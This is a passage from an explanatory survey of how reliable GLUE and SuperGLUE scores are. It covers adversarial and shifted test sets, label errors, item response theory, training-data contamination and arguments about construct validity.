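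Adversarial GLUE kept an automatic alteration only if it fooled three models (a BERT, a RoBERTa and a combination of RoBERTas) and stayed close to the original. Five crowd workers then labelled it, and at least four had to agree on the original label. About 90% of the alterations failed at some stage. The abstract describes these failures as changes of meaning or as examples that misled people, but the paper's breakdown shows that most were rejected before crowd workers saw them, because they did not fool all three models or changed too many words. Of those that reached the crowd workers, between half and 70% failed. This is still a reason for caution about automatic attacks, since a model marked wrong on an altered sentence may be right about what the sentence now means.

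For GLUE-X, Yang and colleagues assembled 15 test sets for eight GLUE tasks, leaving out WNLI. Models trained to classify sentiment in SST-2's film reviews, for example, were tested on reviews from Amazon and Yelp. One of the replacement test sets for RTE was HANS. The table shows average scores for the larger versions of several models. The two GLUE columns differ because the projects used different sets of tasks.

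| Model | GLUE, AdvGLUE's five tasks | AdvGLUE | GLUE, GLUE-X's eight tasks | GLUE-X |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BERT | 85.8 | 33.7 | | |
| ELECTRA | 93.2 | 41.7 | 89.2 | 74.6 |
| RoBERTa | 91.4 | 50.2 | 87.8 | 71.6 |
| T5 | 90.4 | 56.8 | 87.7 | 72.8 |
| ALBERT | 91.9 | 59.2 | | |
| DeBERTa | 92.7 | 60.9 | | |

The AdvGLUE scores are very low largely because of how the researchers chose the examples. An automatic alteration entered the set only if BERT and RoBERTa had got it wrong, so BERT's below-chance scores are unsurprising. The paper also gives a more useful measure of how easily the models are fooled: the share of correctly answered sentences for which each attack method produced an alteration that passed every check. Averaged over the methods, this share was 2% on QQP, 4% on MNLI and QNLI, and 6% to 7% on SST-2 and RTE. An attacker who can try many methods will still often succeed,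 but a user's occasional typing error is much less likely to make a model fail.

The more informative scores come from ELECTRA, T5, ALBERT and DeBERTa, which took no part in the filtering. All four lost more than 30 points, so the alterations exploit weaknesses that different models share. People found the examples much easier. A single crowd worker matched the majority label on 85% to 92% of the altered examples, depending on the task, although this slightly overstates human accuracy because the worker's own answer counted toward the majority.

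Scores fall less on GLUE-X, whose examples were not selected to make particular models fail. ELECTRA, the best of the models, lost 14.6 points. People with a degree in English or a doctorate from an English-speaking country scored 81.3 on samples of the new test sets after receiving instructions and a few examples from GLUE. ELECTRA scored 6.7 points lower than they did, although more than 20 single models had passed the human baseline on the GLUE leaderboard.

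Part of the fall has causes other than shortcuts. People also scored roughly 5 points lower on the replacements than on GLUE, where the human baseline works out at 86.0 without WNLI, though the two groups had different backgrounds and instructions. GLUE-X also tests models trained on MRPC with QQP, and the other way round, although the two datasets define paraphrase differently, so a model loses points for having learned its own dataset's definition well.

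The GLUE scores in this comparison are development-set scores, and the researchers searched for the best settings. That search may explain a point or two of the drop, but not 15 points.

Models that scored higher on the original data usually also scored higher on the replacements, much as Recht and colleagues found for images. GLUE scores are therefore a fair guide to which model will do better on new text, but they overstate how well it will do. The ranking on AdvGLUE is different. ELECTRA came first on GLUE-X but fifth of the six models on AdvGLUE, so handling text from a new source and handling deliberately altered text seem to be separate abilities.

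### What stayed hard on GLUE's diagnostic set

GLUE's organisers had some of these shortcuts in mind when they wrote the diagnostic set, whose hypotheses alone do not give away the labels.

Wang and colleagues had six language-processing researchers label 100 of the diagnostic examples to estimate human performance. The researchers' average score was 0.80 on the three-label version of Matthews correlation, while the best 2018 baseline scored 0.28. By mid-2019, the best system had passed the human estimate on GLUE's main score, but the best result on the diagnostic set was still only 0.42, as Wang and colleagues reported with SuperGLUE.

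The 2018 baselines did well where a single word indicated the answer. Most scored 0.70 or more on sentences with "all" or "every". They did poorly on double negation, where many scores were close to 0, and on restrictivity, where a modifier limits the group that a sentence describes. For example, "Every guest who came late missed dinner" does not entail "Every guest missed dinner". The baselines scored between −0.36 and 0.09 on such pairs.

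Models had similar trouble with downward monotonicity. Normally a sentence stays true when it becomes less specific, but after a negative the direction reverses, so "Nobody owns a dog" entails "Nobody owns a poodle". Wang and colleagues found that models with attention, a mechanism that compares the words of the two sentences, detected the missing or more general word but drew the inference in the wrong direction. A model would make this error if it had learned from MNLI that shorter, vaguer sentences follow from longer ones.

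By 2019 models had improved on double negation, while restrictivity remained hard. The submitted systems could score below chance on downward monotonicity and disjunction ("Ana or Tom called" does not imply that Ana called). These individual results are rough because the diagnostic set spreads its 1,100 examples over 33 phenomena, so many phenomena have only a few dozen examples. Later systems narrowed the overall gap with people. On SuperGLUE's two-label version of the set, BERT scored 0.23, BERT with extra training on MNLI scored 0.38, and DeBERTa came within about 10 points of people by 2021.

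### The Winograd sentences

The Winograd Schema Challenge is meant to require knowledge of the world. In the umbrella example, a reader must know why people lend umbrellas to tell who "she" is. In 2019, the best score on WNLI, GLUE's version of the challenge, jumped from the trivial 65.1% to 90.4%, which would seem to be good evidence of common sense.

Much of the change came from the extra training examples that developers generated with heuristics. For example, they can take any sentence that uses the same noun twice, hide the second use and ask which noun belongs in the gap. These examples need no manual labeling and give the model practice in deciding what a gap or a pronoun refers to.

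The format of the task also matters. WNLI does not mark the pronoun that a name has replaced, so the model has to work out from a few hundred examples that the task is about pronouns. SuperGLUE's WSC does mark the pronoun, but BERT still scored only 64.3%, slightly below the score for always giving the more common answer. Wang and colleagues attributed this to the small training set and the lack of generated examples.

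A format closer to pretraining worked much better. With only 32 examples each, PET, which uses fill-in-the-blank questions, scored 88.4% on the WSC test set and GPT-3 scored 80.1%. Both used stronger language models than BERT, so the format does not account for the whole difference. But these models are pretrained to predict missing or following words, and questions in that form let them use what they have already learned.

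Sceptics can fairly conclude that these scores depend heavily on engineering. Rephrasing the questions can raise a model's WNLI score from near the trivial baseline to near 90 without adding to its knowledge of the world. A score of 65 was therefore weak evidence that a model lacked common sense, and a score of 90 is weaker evidence that a model has it, since the developers had found a way to train models for this one kind of question. Wang and colleagues had warned in 2018 that WNLI scores each candidate separately, so its results do not correspond systematically to results on the original challenge, where a system chooses between the candidates.

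The sceptical case has limits, because extra examples and a better format do not give a model the answers to new test sentences, and the simplest shortcuts seem to be missing from this kind of data. One dataset that Poliak and colleagues tested consists of pronoun sentences converted to entailment just as in WNLI, and their hypothesis-only network scored 50.0% on it, no better than guessing. A model that gets 90% of such sentences right must be using the context somehow. It is harder to know whether it understands the situation or relies on a subtler regularity in how people write, especially as SuperGLUE's test items are more straightforward than true Winograd sentences.

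### Larger models and newer ones

Many of these failures shrank as models improved. On the original COPA, the gap between easy and hard items was 12 points for BERT and 6 for RoBERTa. DeBERTa scored 27 points more than BERT on AdvGLUE, but only 7 points more on the ordinary data. The best COPA score in 2019 was 84.4%, and DeBERTa reached 98.4% in 2021. *From Test-Taking to Test-Making* (2024) describes COPA's difficulty in the past tense.

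The failures are therefore specific to certain combinations of model and training data, and they are poor evidence of what language models can never do. Nearly all of the systems tested date from 2018 to 2022. They learned the tasks from thousands of labelled examples and could also pick up the habits of the people who wrote them. A large language model of 2026 can answer an entailment question from an instruction alone, so it is less likely to pick up the patterns in MNLI. However, its training text may have included HANS or the COPA items, which could also explain a high score.

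Altering the input remains a useful test for such models. In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) report that models which appear perfectly reliable at following a standard prompt often fail when it is reworded, reordered or made noisy. They studied instruction following, not GLUE's tasks, but the weakness is of the same kind, because the models fail when the surface of a request changes and its meaning does not.

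Joshi and colleagues also caution that language models can give different answers to the same prompt even with random sampling switched off, because of small numerical differences in how computers process requests together. According to earlier studies they cite, accuracy on the same set of questions has varied by ten points or more between such runs. A researcher who asks each original and altered question only once could mistake this variation for an effect of the alteration, so both versions need several runs.

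## Errors in the labels, and benchmark items in training data

If a label in GLUE or SuperGLUE is wrong, a system loses credit for a correct answer. A model can also gain credit for an item by recalling its label, if both appeared in its training text. Researchers study both problems by examining the datasets and the training text.

### Wrong labels and disputed ones

Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, looked for faulty items in BoolQ, CB, MultiRC, RTE and WiC, five SuperGLUE tasks on which people had scored suspiciously low. Some of the labels they found are plainly wrong. One BoolQ passage describes shower gel as a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, yet the label for the question "is it bad to wash your hair with shower gel" is "yes". In MultiRC, an article reports that an art collector died at 81. The labels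 mark "At the age of 81" and "80 years old" as correct answers but "81" and "80" as incorrect.

Other complaints are weaker. In several CB items, a speaker says something like "I don't think they should abolish it", and this is labelled as contradicting "they should abolish it". Declerck and colleagues object that not believing something doesn't make it false. But CB is about what the speaker is committed to, and a person who says this normally means "they shouldn't abolish it".

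Because they went looking for bad items, their list can't show how common errors are. Measuring that would require relabeling a random sample. As a rough guide, *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025) cites an average error rate of 3.3% in ten commonly used datasets. An error rate of that size would greatly lower the highest score a correct reader could get on MultiRC's exact-match metric. A question has 5.4 answer options on average, so if 3.3% of the option labels were wrong at random, about 17% of the questions would contain at least one wrong label, and a reader who judged every option correctly would be marked wrong on all of those questions.

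People also disagree about items that are not clearly mislabelled. At a language technology conference in Copenhagen, 25 participants judged six WiC items for Declerck and colleagues. For one item, they had to decide whether "line" has the same sense in "I tried to make a call, but the line was dead" and "A dedicated line". The dataset's label is yes, but 14 of the 25 said no. On items with "love" and "work", 16 agreed with the label and 9 did not. Six items are too few to generalise from, and many of the participants were probably not native speakers of English.

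Leaderboard scores are another hint that WiC's labels are hard to match. The five best systems that Declerck and colleagues list scored between 77.1 and 77.7 on WiC, and DeBERTa had scored 77.5 in early 2021. Scores would level off like this if some of the labels were unpredictable, but these models could also share a weakness.

### What label errors do near the top of the scale

Suppose that a share *e* of the labels in a two-way task is wrong at random. A system with true accuracy *a* will then score

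a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e,

where the second term is credit for wrong answers that happen to match wrong labels. With *e* at 3.3%, a perfect system scores 96.7%, and a true difference of 2 points between two systems shrinks to about 1.9. Random label errors therefore hardly disturb comparisons in the middle of the scale, but they put a cap on the score.

Label errors matter much more when the best systems miss only a few items. On COPA, Vega v2's score of 99.4 is 497 right answers out of 500 and ST-MoE's 99.2 is 496, so one wrong label could erase Vega v2's lead.

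The cap holds only if the errors are random. If annotators made the same kind of mistake in the training set and the test set, a model can learn to reproduce it. Nangia and Bowman's study of human performance provides some evidence of this. Declerck and colleagues point out that on some GLUE tasks, systems scored lower on the items where all five people agreed than on the whole test set. Those items have the fewest ambiguities and errors, so a system that did worse on them had probably learned patterns peculiar to the dataset.

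### The replaced release of QNLI

Wang and colleagues replaced the first release of QNLI because it had a fault that affected the whole task. They report in a footnote that systems could solve the old version as an easier task, but do not explain there what that task was.

Scores on the two QNLI releases are not comparable, and papers from 2018 and early 2019 may have used either. QNLI makes up one ninth of the overall GLUE score, so if a system scored 9 points higher on the faulty release, its overall score would be one point too high. Readers comparing early GLUE results should check which release each paper used, or leave QNLI out.

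### Which items still separate strong systems

Even a correctly labeled test item can't help rank strong systems if they all answer it correctly. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, estimates how useful each item is from the pattern of right and wrong answers across many test-takers. *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory* (Vania, Htut and colleagues, 2021) applied it to 29 English datasets, including RTE, MNLI, CB, COPA, WSC, WiC and BoolQ.

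Their version gives each system an ability θ and each item three numbers: a difficulty β, a discrimination α, which sets how sharply the item divides weak systems from strong ones, and a guessing value γ, the chance that a very weak system gets it right. The probability of a right answer is

γ + (1 − γ) / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β))).

If two strong systems, with abilities of 1.0 and 1.5, answer a yes/no item with γ = 0.5, α = 2 and a difficulty of −2, both are right more than 99.8% of the time, so the item barely distinguishes them. If the difficulty is 1, the weaker system is right 75% of the time and the stronger one 87%.

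Vania and colleagues fitted the formula to the answers of 18 models, ranging from small ones trained on a million words to RoBERTa and ALBERT. They recorded each model's answers at five stages of training, which gave 90 sets of answers. They then measured how steeply each item's curve rises at the ability of the best model. Where the curve is steep, a slightly better model would be noticeably more likely to answer correctly.

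CB and MNLI were among the three datasets with the least room left, and none of the seven GLUE and SuperGLUE tasks was among the three with the most. BoolQ had a different weakness, in that many of its items were easy to guess. About 56% had a guessing value above 0.5, compared with about 12% of all items in the study. Its 20 hardest items all had the answer "no" and 19 of its 20 easiest had "yes", the more common label, so a system that leans towards "yes" would do well on much of BoolQ without reading closely.

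The MNLI result is solid because it rests on nearly 10,000 items, but the CB result rests on only 28. The official test labels are hidden, so Vania and colleagues tested on half of each development set, which also left just 50 items for COPA and 52 for WSC. Later leaderboard scores still support the CB result, since Vega v2 reached 98.6 on that task.

The same theory can help find bad labels. If weaker systems answer an item correctly more often than stronger ones, its label is suspect. Declerck and colleagues cite a study of SQuAD, the source of QNLI, that found a much higher rate of annotation error in such items. The model that Vania and colleagues fitted assumes that stronger systems are more likely to answer any given item correctly, so it could not have revealed items of this kind.

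### How benchmark items get into training text

Large language models learn from text collected from the web, which may contain benchmark items. This is called contamination, and *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways it can happen. A dataset's creators may have taken its text from the web, as with BoolQ's Wikipedia passages and ReCoRD's news articles, or someone may upload the finished dataset, for example to GitHub.

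Training on a Wikipedia passage used in BoolQ gives a model information about the subject but not the question or the answer, whereas training on an uploaded development file may expose it to the passage, question and answer together.

ReCoRD's items are sentences from news stories with a name removed, so a model's training data may include the original story with the name in place.

### Matching word sequences

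The oldest method is to search the training text for the benchmark's words. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* describes how OpenAI did this for GPT-3 in 2020. The researchers flagged an item if it shared a long enough sequence of words with the training text, ignoring punctuation and capital letters. The required length was 9 words for COPA and 13 for the other SuperGLUE tasks. They then compared GPT-3's accuracy on the flagged items with its accuracy on the rest. The table gives the results for SuperGLUE's development sets.

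| Task | Items flagged | Accuracy on flagged items | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ReCoRD | 6,110 of 10,000 | 90.3 | 88.2 |
| BoolQ | 1,955 of 3,270 | 75.8 | 76.3 |
| MultiRC | 558 of 953 | 73.4 | 75.3 |
| WSC | 42 of 104 | 73.8 | 79.0 |
| WiC | 49 of 638 | 53.1 | 51.3 |
| RTE | 21 of 277 | 71.4 | 71.5 |
| CB | 4 of 56 | 100.0 | 78.8 |
| COPA | 3 of 100 | 100.0 | 92.8 |

Only ReCoRD shows a clear effect. The gap of 2.1 points is more than three times its standard error, and the flagged items raise the overall score by 1.3 points. This may be because ReCoRD's source text can contain the answers, but the flagged items may also be easier. OpenAI's researchers saw similar shifts across their benchmarks in smaller models, which are less able to memorise.

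For BoolQ and MultiRC, heavy overlap with the training text did not visibly raise the model's scores. The researchers inspected three similar reading datasets by hand and found the passages in the training text but not the questions and answers. For RTE, CB and COPA, the flagged items are too few to support a conclusion. The researchers also found 132 items of the original Winograd Schema Challenge in the training text, in a different format. GPT-3 scored 88.6 on the whole set and 86.2 on the unflagged items.

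"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports that OpenAI tried to remove overlaps with benchmark development and test sets from the training data, but a bug left many of them in place, and training the model again would have cost too much.

Larger training collections contain more matches. *GLaM* (2021), a paper on a Google model trained on 1.6 trillion word pieces, reports that a similar search flagged 3,013 of BoolQ's 3,270 development items and 15 of CB's 56.

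The share of benchmark items found in training data depends heavily on how strict the search is. Dodge and colleagues searched C4, the web text that Google used to train T5, and required the whole input, or a whole sentence of it, to match. They found only 2.4% of BoolQ's test inputs. On GLUE's test sets, the share ranged from 1.8% for QNLI's questions, which annotators wrote, to 53.6% for its sentences, which come from Wikipedia. For RTE, it was 6.0% for one sentence of the pair and 10.8% for the other.

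They also looked for the labels in the unfiltered April 2019 web crawl behind C4. Files for many GLUE and SuperGLUE tasks were easy to find on GitHub, so they searched the crawl for phrases from those files and read the matching pages. None was a copy of a dataset with its labels.

That result covers one crawl, but *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) searched four training collections for the test items of 82 datasets. It counted an item only if all the parts of its input occurred in the same document. It found that 67 of the datasets did not appear to any significant extent. But the whole COPA test set was in RedPajama, an open training collection, and some of the collections also contained WSC, WiC and RTE items. COPA's creators wrote its items by hand, so a complete match almost certainly means that someone had uploaded the dataset. The search covered only inputs, so it doesn't show whether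 the answers were there too.

### Testing the model itself

Companies often keep their training text private, so researchers have developed tests that need only the model. In a completion test, they give the model the first half of an item and ask it to write the rest. If it reproduces a long, unusual second half word for word, the item was probably in its training data.

If a model can reproduce a benchmark item, that is weaker evidence that the item was in its training data when the item is short or predictable. In WNLI, the second sentence mostly repeats words from the first, so a model could produce it without having seen the dataset.

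*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) uses a stricter version. The researchers gave a model five solved examples and one new question, and let it keep writing after its answer. They checked whether it then wrote other test items that were not in its input, complete with question, options and correct answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 85% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA.

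None of the 20 benchmarks in that study belongs to GLUE or SuperGLUE. The closest is WinoGrande, a large set of Winograd-style sentences, where the four models matched between 12.6% and 14.4% of the items. The researchers did not count these matches as signs of leakage because WinoGrande consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences, and a model can produce one from the other.

Another test uses the order of the items in a dataset file, which is often arbitrary. The researcher measures the probability the model assigns to the file in its published order, and then in, say, 99 random orders. If the model has never seen the file, the published order has a 1 in 100 chance of being the most probable. Singh (2026) notes in *LeakScale* that tests of this kind have exact guarantees against false alarms. They require access to the model's probabilities and an order that really is arbitrary. MultiRC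 would need special care because its questions come in groups that share a paragraph, and a model could assign the published order a higher probability just because it keeps each group together.

It is harder to tell from a model's probabilities whether it has seen one particular item. According to *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026), these probabilities can be a weak signal for modern models, and small changes in wording can change the result.

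Some researchers instead compare scores across successive models. *Task Contamination* (2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-3 models, from the original to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Accuracy rose from 50.5 to 84.8 on RTE, from 57.7 to 85.9 on WNLI and from 47.0 to 97.0 on COPA, but fell slightly on SST-2, from 91.7 to 90.1. Contamination or better training in following instructions could produce gains like these, and the figures don't distinguish between the two causes.

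### How much contamination changes a score

If a model remembers the labels of a share *m* of the items, and would have answered a share *p* of those correctly anyway, its score rises by m(1 − p). Remembering a fifth of RTE's development set adds 6 points for a model that would otherwise get 70% right and 2 points for one that would get 90%. On 277 items, 2 points is about one standard error, which is too small to detect from the score alone. Because contamination helps weaker models more, it can also shrink or reverse real differences between models.

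Singh measured the effect of contamination by controlling what each model was trained on. In each of 2,048 new programming tasks, a private fact determined which of four options was right. Singh trained one copy of a model on the facts for half the tasks and another copy on the facts for the other half, then compared the two copies on each task. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points, depending on the model and the programming language. The gains persisted when Singh reworded the tasks, so a search for exact matches can miss contamination that affects scores. These gains do not estimate the effect of contamination on RTE or COPA scores, because an unexposed model could only guess and each fact appeared 64 times in training.

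*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* recalculated each model's average score, giving no credit for items the model had reproduced. DeepSeek's model lost 1.5 points and Baidu's lost 16.6, which moved it from first of the four to last. These drops overstate the effect of the detected leaks, since a model might have solved some of those items anyway, but they leave out any leaks the test missed.

### Why development sets suffer more

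The organisers of GLUE and SuperGLUE released the development files with labels and the test files with only the inputs. A model that has memorised both files therefore gains much more on the development set than on the test set, and its development score will be too high even if nobody used that set to make choices about the model.

The usual precautions against selection don't correct for memorisation. If researchers choose a model on one half of the development set and report its score on the other, a model that has memorised the file has still memorised both halves. A larger development set reduces the inflation from selection but not from memorisation, because remembering a fifth of the labels adds as much to the score on 10,000 items as on 277.

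Hidden test labels protect only some of the tasks, because five of GLUE's nine tasks come from datasets that others had already released. Dodge and colleagues found original test files on GitHub for SST-2, MRPC, STS-B and one of the competitions that make up RTE. They also found the whole CommitmentBank, the source of CB, and a file of COPA's test items.

*Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (2024) collected reports of contamination across many benchmarks, including 317 for test sets and 95 for development sets. The difference may only reflect which sets researchers checked.

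Label contamination probably had little effect on the scores of the fine-tuned models of 2018 to 2020, because they learned from smaller collections of text and the search of the 2019 crawl found no labelled copies. Models that answer from an instruction alone are more exposed to it. *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (2023) points out that benchmark data can also enter a model's training data when developers fine-tune it to follow instructions or update it after release.

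*When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) also counts training on another portion of the same benchmark as a form of contamination. This is not a problem for a fine-tuned BERT, which is meant to learn from the training set. But if a large model has already trained on RTE's 2,490 training examples, its score with no examples in the prompt does not measure how well it handles an unfamiliar task, even if it has never seen any of the development set.

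## Arguments about whether the scores measure understanding

GLUE has nine tasks and SuperGLUE has eight, while people use their understanding of language whenever they read or listen. Treating a score as a measure of understanding therefore requires an inference from a few tasks to a general ability, even if every label is right, the model never saw the test items in training, and nobody chose the model by its score on them. Researchers disagree about how far a benchmark can support that inference.

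### What the benchmarks' authors claimed

In 2018 Wang and colleagues described the human ability to understand language as general, flexible and robust. They wanted models that go beyond "the detection of superficial correspondences between inputs and outputs", but gave no further definition of understanding. They noted that their diagnostic examples concern "ungrounded" understanding, which leaves out the connection between words and what they refer to.

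The stated aim of SuperGLUE is to provide a "simple, hard-to-game measure of progress" towards systems that can understand English across tasks. This aim is mostly modest, because such a measure only has to rise when systems improve and can be useful long before any system understands much. Wang and colleagues treated GLUE in the same way when a system passed the estimate of human performance on it in 2019. They concluded that GLUE no longer worked as a measure of progress, although much remained to be done towards its goals.

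In a 2020 talk, Bowman said "We clearly haven't solved NLU" (natural language understanding) and illustrated the point with two examples from the diagnostic set. "I ate pizza with olives" entails "I ate olives", but "I ate pizza with some friends" does not entail "I ate some friends".

"SuperGLUE: A Stickier Benchmark for General-Purpose Language Understanding Systems" says that both benchmarks aim to provide a "hard-to-game" measure of progress, but it is doubtful that they are hard to game. Without anyone trying to game MNLI, one of the GLUE tasks, BERT scored 84% on it while mostly following a word-overlap rule.

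### Construct validity

Psychologists faced this problem first, because nobody can observe a personality directly. They use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark's construct validity as the degree to which its score provides evidence for claims about the thing of interest. Validity therefore depends on the claim as well as the test. RTE accuracy may be good evidence that one model answers questions like RTE's better than another, but poor evidence that either model understands English.

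Several kinds of evidence bear on a test's validity. A test has content validity if its tasks cover every important aspect of the ability. It has convergent validity if its scores agree with scores on other tests of the same ability, and discriminant validity if they don't simply follow scores on tests of something else. It has predictive validity if its scores predict later performance.

GLUE is best at predicting how models will perform on other data, since models that scored higher on it usually also scored higher on GLUE-X's replacement data. It is worse at distinguishing models that understand language from models that don't. On MNLI, a classifier that never saw the premise, and so could not judge entailment, still beat guessing by nearly 20 points.

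Papers that introduce benchmarks often give weak evidence of validity. Bean and colleagues searched the 2018–2024 proceedings of six leading conferences, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. Of these papers, 78% defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, though nearly half of those definitions were contested. About 53% gave some evidence of construct validity, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These figures are rough because reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

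### From one answer to an ability

For example, one passage in BoolQ's development set describes Barq's, an American soft drink, and mentions that the Barq family owns the brand while the Coca-Cola Company bottles it. The question is "is barq's root beer a pepsi product", and the right answer is no.

A person would notice the bottler, remember that Pepsi is a competitor of Coca-Cola, and conclude that the drink isn't Pepsi's. A program could reach the same answer because the word "pepsi" never occurs in the passage. It could also ignore the passage and rely on sentences about Barq's and Coca-Cola from its pretraining text, or it could guess.

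BERT scored 77.4% on the 3,245 questions in the full test set, while always answering "yes" scores 62.3%. The standard error is about 0.85 points, so the 15-point gap can't come from lucky guessing. But BERT could still have reached that score with the missing-word rule or a mixture of similar rules. To test this, a researcher could write a second version of the item in which PepsiCo owns and bottles the drink, and check whether the model's answer changes to "yes".

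Passing such checks shows only that a model can answer questions like BoolQ's. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) distinguish a task, such as answering questions about a paragraph, from a benchmark, which tests the task with particular texts and a particular metric. They see no general way to prove that a benchmark measures its task. For instance, they point out that the real searches in another collection of Google questions reflect what people think a search engine can answer. This applies to BoolQ too.

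Inferring an ability from the task is harder, because the item tests both knowledge of the language and knowledge of the world. A reader who had never heard of Pepsi could understand every sentence about Barq's and still not know the answer. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, object that GLUE and SuperGLUE treat these two kinds of knowledge as if they were similar in scope. Knowledge of English is fairly self-contained and carries over from one text to another, whereas knowledge of the world is open-ended.

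Raji and colleagues accept that understanding needs both, but object that a single score can't show which one a model lacks. As a partial remedy, Bean and colleagues suggest testing the required knowledge separately and adjusting the score. SuperGLUE's scoring makes no such adjustment.

### From a set of tasks to "general" understanding

Raji and colleagues argue that a benchmark cannot represent general ability, because a dataset is finite and comes from particular people and places, while general ability is open-ended. Nor, they argue, would adding more tasks solve this. They compare such benchmarks to the museum in the children's book that gives their paper its title. Grover, a Muppet, visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the whole wide world, but its rooms follow no plan and the door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

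Raji and colleagues also criticize how GLUE's tasks were chosen. They would expect a theory of a cognitive ability to guide the choice of tasks that test it, but they see GLUE's tasks as a sample of convenience. Two single-sentence tasks, a few similarity tasks and four entailment tasks are not very diverse compared with what people do with language. Raji and colleagues point to pragmatics (what speakers mean beyond their literal words) and negation as gaps.

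Some details of this critique are wrong. The call that drew 30 proposals was for SuperGLUE, and GLUE has three similarity tasks, not two. GLUE's diagnostic set does test negation, and SuperGLUE's CB task, which tests what a writer is committed to, comes close to testing pragmatics. The objection to the overall scores still holds, because the diagnostic set doesn't count towards GLUE's score and CB is only one of SuperGLUE's eight tasks.

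The argument that a finite benchmark cannot measure general understanding would rule out every test, since all tests are finite. A driving test covers only a few streets, but it still gives evidence of how someone drives on others if the examiner picks a fair range of conditions. The lack of a sampling plan is a stronger objection to GLUE and SuperGLUE.

Success at all eight SuperGLUE tasks would be limited evidence of general ability in English, even if the tasks had been drawn at random from everything people do with the language. A system that fails at 31% of all such tasks would still pass eight random ones about 5% of the time, so eight successes could not confidently rule out a failure rate of up to 31%. The tasks were also far from random, since SuperGLUE's creators kept those on which BERT did badly.

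A statistical reply to Raji and colleagues is that researchers can look for an ability that many imperfect tests share. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) starts from the point that contamination and annotator errors damage individual benchmarks, while researchers ultimately want estimates of abilities. With many separate measurements, errors should average out, provided that researchers apply the formal models of measurement theory. In one of the simplest models of this kind, system *i* gets the following score on task *j*:

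x_ij = μ_j + λ_j θ_i + ε_ij

Here μ_j is the average score on the task, θ_i is the system's ability, λ_j is how strongly the task depends on that ability, and ε_ij is error. If scores and abilities are standardized and two tasks have λ values of 0.9 and 0.8, their scores should correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 across systems.

Researchers could fit such a model to the leaderboards. A good fit would show that the tasks have something in common, which would partly answer the objection that the collection is arbitrary, but it wouldn't show that the common factor, θ, is understanding. Larger models with more pretraining tend to do better on every task, and θ might partly reflect skill at picking up annotators' habits. Averaging the scores also doesn't remove an error that all the tasks share.

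In *Targeting the Benchmark*, Schlangen (2020) points out that researchers usually don't state why a better score counts as progress or what it is progress towards. The problem persisted after GLUE, and in a later talk Schlangen (2024) mocks the evaluation of newer language models with an equation in which understanding is the sum of code, common sense, world knowledge, reading comprehension, maths and exams.

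Raji and colleagues would use benchmarks only for narrow, well-described tasks and study broader abilities by other means, such as systematic test suites and error analysis. On their view, a right answer to the question about Barq's root beer is evidence that a model can answer yes/no questions from encyclopedia paragraphs, and averaging the task's score with those of seven others doesn't make it evidence of a broader ability.

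### Four criteria for repairing benchmarks

Bowman and Dahl agree that evaluation of language understanding is broken, but think researchers can repair it. They want tests of understanding within a specific task, variety of language and subject area, so they aren't defending a general score and disagree with Raji and colleagues less than it seems. They set four criteria for benchmarks and believe that no existing benchmark for a difficult, broad task meets all of them.

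A benchmark first needs to be valid. Its test data should cover the full range of language in its domain, plausibly test every behaviour the task requires, and contain no cues that let a system get close to human scores without those behaviours. A system that clearly improves on a valid benchmark should then improve similarly on any other reasonable data for the same task. MNLI also fails in the reverse direction, because BERT's MNLI score barely changed when McCoy and colleagues trained it to stop using the word-overlap shortcut.

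Bowman and Dahl find no easy source of valid test data. Experts tend to write examples of whatever linguists already study, and crowd workers repeat easy cases. Bowman and Dahl also reject the popular practice of keeping only the examples that a current model gets wrong. This can remove examples that test skills the model has already mastered, and it rewards a new model for making different mistakes instead of fewer.

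WinoGrande, the large set of Winograd-style sentences, provides evidence for both sides of this argument. According to Quanta Magazine, its creators used a fairly simple AI method to discard sentences that were too easily solved. Models that had matched people on the original Winograd sentences scored much lower on the remaining ones, while people still scored very high. People's scores show that the remaining sentences were fair, but the filtering makes it hard to interpret how much the models' scores fell.

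The second criterion is reliable annotation, which requires dealing with ambiguous examples as well as removing mistakes. Bowman and Dahl ask whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich". Most American speakers would probably say no, but some regulators have argued that a burrito is a sandwich. Bowman and Dahl cite a finding that about 20% of the examples across several entailment datasets are significantly ambiguous. The Barq's question would also have been ambiguous if it had asked about Coca-Cola instead of Pepsi, because Coca-Cola bottles the drink but a family owns it. Organisers can discard such items, as CB's did by keeping only those with high agreement, or ask models to predict how the annotators' answers divide.

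Statistical power, the third criterion, requires more examples as models improve. Going from 98% to 98.1% accuracy removes the same share of errors as going from 80% to 81%, but takes about 100 times as many examples to detect. Bowman and Dahl estimate that 500,000 entailment examples with ten annotations each would cost over $1 million. SuperGLUE's COPA, on which the best systems miss three or four of 500 items, is far too small.

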